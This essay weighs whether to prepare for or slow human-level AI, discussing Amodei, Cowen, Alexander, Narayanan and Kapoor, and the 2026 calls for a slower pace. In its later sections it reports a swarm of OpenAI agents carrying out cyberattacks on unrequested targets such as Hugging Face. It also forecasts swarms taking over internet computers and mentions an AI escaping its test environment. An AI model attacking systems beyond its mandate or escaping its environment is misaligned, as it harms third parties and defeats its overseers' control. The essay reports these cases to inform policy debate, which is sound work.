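Early safety work can be useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But this argument applies more to technical research than to laws and inspectors, which may also take the longest to put in place.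 In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow.

### Russell's aliens

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay borrows a comparison from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers picked up radio signals, saw a spaceship through their telescopes and knew it would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about the landing today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who proposes waiting should be asked for a schedule of what to do and how many years before the landing to begin each step. Someone without a schedule is probably putting the work off. If he is right that no sign will persuade everyone, planning to wait for a clear sign doesn't count as a schedule either.

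The comparison shows that a distant date doesn't justify doing nothing, but it assumes that the aliens are certain to come and that everyone knows when. We know neither of these things about human-level AI. If the ship might land at any time between three and fifty years from now, there is more reason to hurry. If astronomers aren't sure that the object is a ship, there is less reason to spend a fortune preparing for the landing, and it would be sensible to buy a better telescope first.

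### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what to conclude from not knowing whether AI might destroy humanity. The same reasoning applies to not knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, pointed out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new. He concluded that we should respond to predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and that "we should take the plunge."

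Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. He then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected the three he could think of:

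- Inventions have almost never threatened humanity. But Alexander could reply that more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and ignorance doesn't tell us which comparison to use.
- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. But anyone can lengthen the list by splitting the harmless outcomes more finely, and the danger stays the same.
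- Nobody has proved that there is a danger. But early in 2020 nobody had proved that the new coronavirus spread between people either.

Cowen's essay contains a better argument than any of these, one that doesn't depend on ignorance. He thinks the long period of relative peace and slow technological change is ending anyway, so no country can choose to keep things as they are. In his view, AI brings large benefits and may help with other dangers, while delay could let China take the lead. He also supports AI safety work and has funded some of it. In the podcast episode announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

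These are claims about the downsides of the alternatives, and Alexander doesn't address them with his starship example. But Cowen is inconsistent when he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, because that is the kind of long-term forecast he says nobody can make.

Ignorance doesn't justify alarm either. Alexander says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If we applied this rule separately to the statements that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, in ten to twenty years, and later or never, the three chances would add up to 150%. Any usable estimate has to draw on some knowledge of AI, as Alexander's own 33% chance of human extinction is meant to.

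### Resilience or restriction

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against drastic precautions. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Such a technology can transform society, but it takes decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

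They object to calculations like the one about safeguards above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Whether a policy would help or harm is uncertain too. To guard against a superintelligence, a government might restrict powerful AI to a few companies that it can watch closely. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and makes everyone dependent on a few systems. Making AI widely available reduces those risks but makes powerful AI harder to watch, so a compromise may not protect against either danger.

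Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Most of the measures they list would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- early warning systems;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- more technical expertise in government.

This disagreement is about which preparations to make, and it does not refute the lead-time argument. An early warning system also takes years to build, and anyone who decides to wait is betting that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive early, even if they refuse to estimate the probability.

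Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for resilience comes mainly from computer security. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they note that programs that find far more software flaws than any person could have been freely available for years. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders used them to repair their own systems. US export restrictions on encryption software, by contrast, held back the technology that later made online banking possible. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

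Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, but the victims recovered. Resilience helps less against a harm from which nobody can recover, which is the kind Alexander had in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience so far, so even a legislator who accepts their whole argument would still have a lot to prepare.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a published keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. METR's report on Anthropic makes that exception harder to ignore. Policymakers would need to agree in advance on what counts as a discontinuity, or each side will interpret new evidence in its own favour.

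People who take self-improving AI more seriously have arrived at a similar rule. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan recommend taking "low-regret" measures now, so that the United States could slow AI research later if the danger proves real and would lose little if it doesn't.

### The price of a false alarm

Restrictions have downsides even if human-level AI never arrives. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others design the vaccine, and that a ban would prevent both. The article still favours having independent experts test and approve the most powerful systems. Amodei asks for a slowdown, but in the same essay he illustrates the harm delay can do with the example of his father, who died of a disease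 that became curable a few years later.

Attention is limited as well. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that talk of superintelligence distracts from ordinary questions, such as who checks a system's output and who is accountable when it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses, discrimination and mass surveillance among the harms that matter more if AI is a normal technology. None of these writers measures how much attention the distant risk takes from the present ones. Some precautions also address both. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover a biased hiring program as well as an AI that escapes its test environment.

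False alarms also damage trust. AI research has lost funding before, after researchers promised too much. In 1973, eight years after Simon's twenty-year forecast, the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain withdrew most of its support. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says that a great disappointment is again more likely than a catastrophe. Another collapse would probably reduce funding for work on safeguards, much of which AI companies pay for, and fewer people would listen to the next warning.

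Caution about claims protects against this. Someone who says in 2026 that human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving within eight years won't be discredited if it hasn't arrived by 2034. Announcing it for 2027 to get a law passed may make the next law harder to pass if the prediction proves wrong. But too little preparation can also lead to bad laws. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that, without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation.

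### Sceptics who want precautions

Someone who doubts that human-level AI is near can still favor caution. Marcus told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, much as new medicines do. He considers existing systems unreliable and easy to misuse, so his reasons don't depend on when human-level AI arrives. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence but still expects the attempt to cause damage.

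In November 2026, Williams addressed sceptics who accept that AI is advancing quickly. He divided the view they oppose into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He says good sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale of these predicted changes, not their direction. Self-improvement may be slower than its believers expect, superintelligence may be weaker and more uneven, and the transformation may be more gradual.

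One of those arguments is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable starting point, but the answer depends on which past events we compare AI with, a weakness Alexander also found in arguments from past inventions. Williams doesn't think the argument settles the matter, and he says the chance that sceptics are wrong should "weigh heavily on collective decision making." A sceptic who puts that chance at 10% can say that human-level AI is probably far away and still vote for the safeguards.

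### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down, although nobody had settled how close human-level AI was. One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

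Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. By contrast, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

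The incident is the firmer of Amodei's two reasons, because it has already happened. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled only partly supports the other reason, since METR was very unsure how much of the speedup AI had caused. His forecast of what a swarm could do is a guess, though people can check it by September 2027. Readers can doubt all his claims about speed and still agree that evaluators should be inside the companies.

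They may also suspect his motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. A slowdown that binds every company would also preserve the lead of those in front. But *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Even a sincere chief executive would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone.

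Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to protect American dominance.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In the invented example, delaying AI's arrival by two years would lower the chance of being caught without safeguards from 20% to 15%, because AI that would have come in years six to eight would instead come after the safeguards were ready. That holds only if work on the safeguards continues at full speed. If researchers need each new generation of models to learn what to guard against, a slowdown could delay the safeguards by two years as well, and the chance would still be 20%. Amodei argues that today's models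 already give researchers an "almost endless gold mine of insight", enough to fill the extra time.
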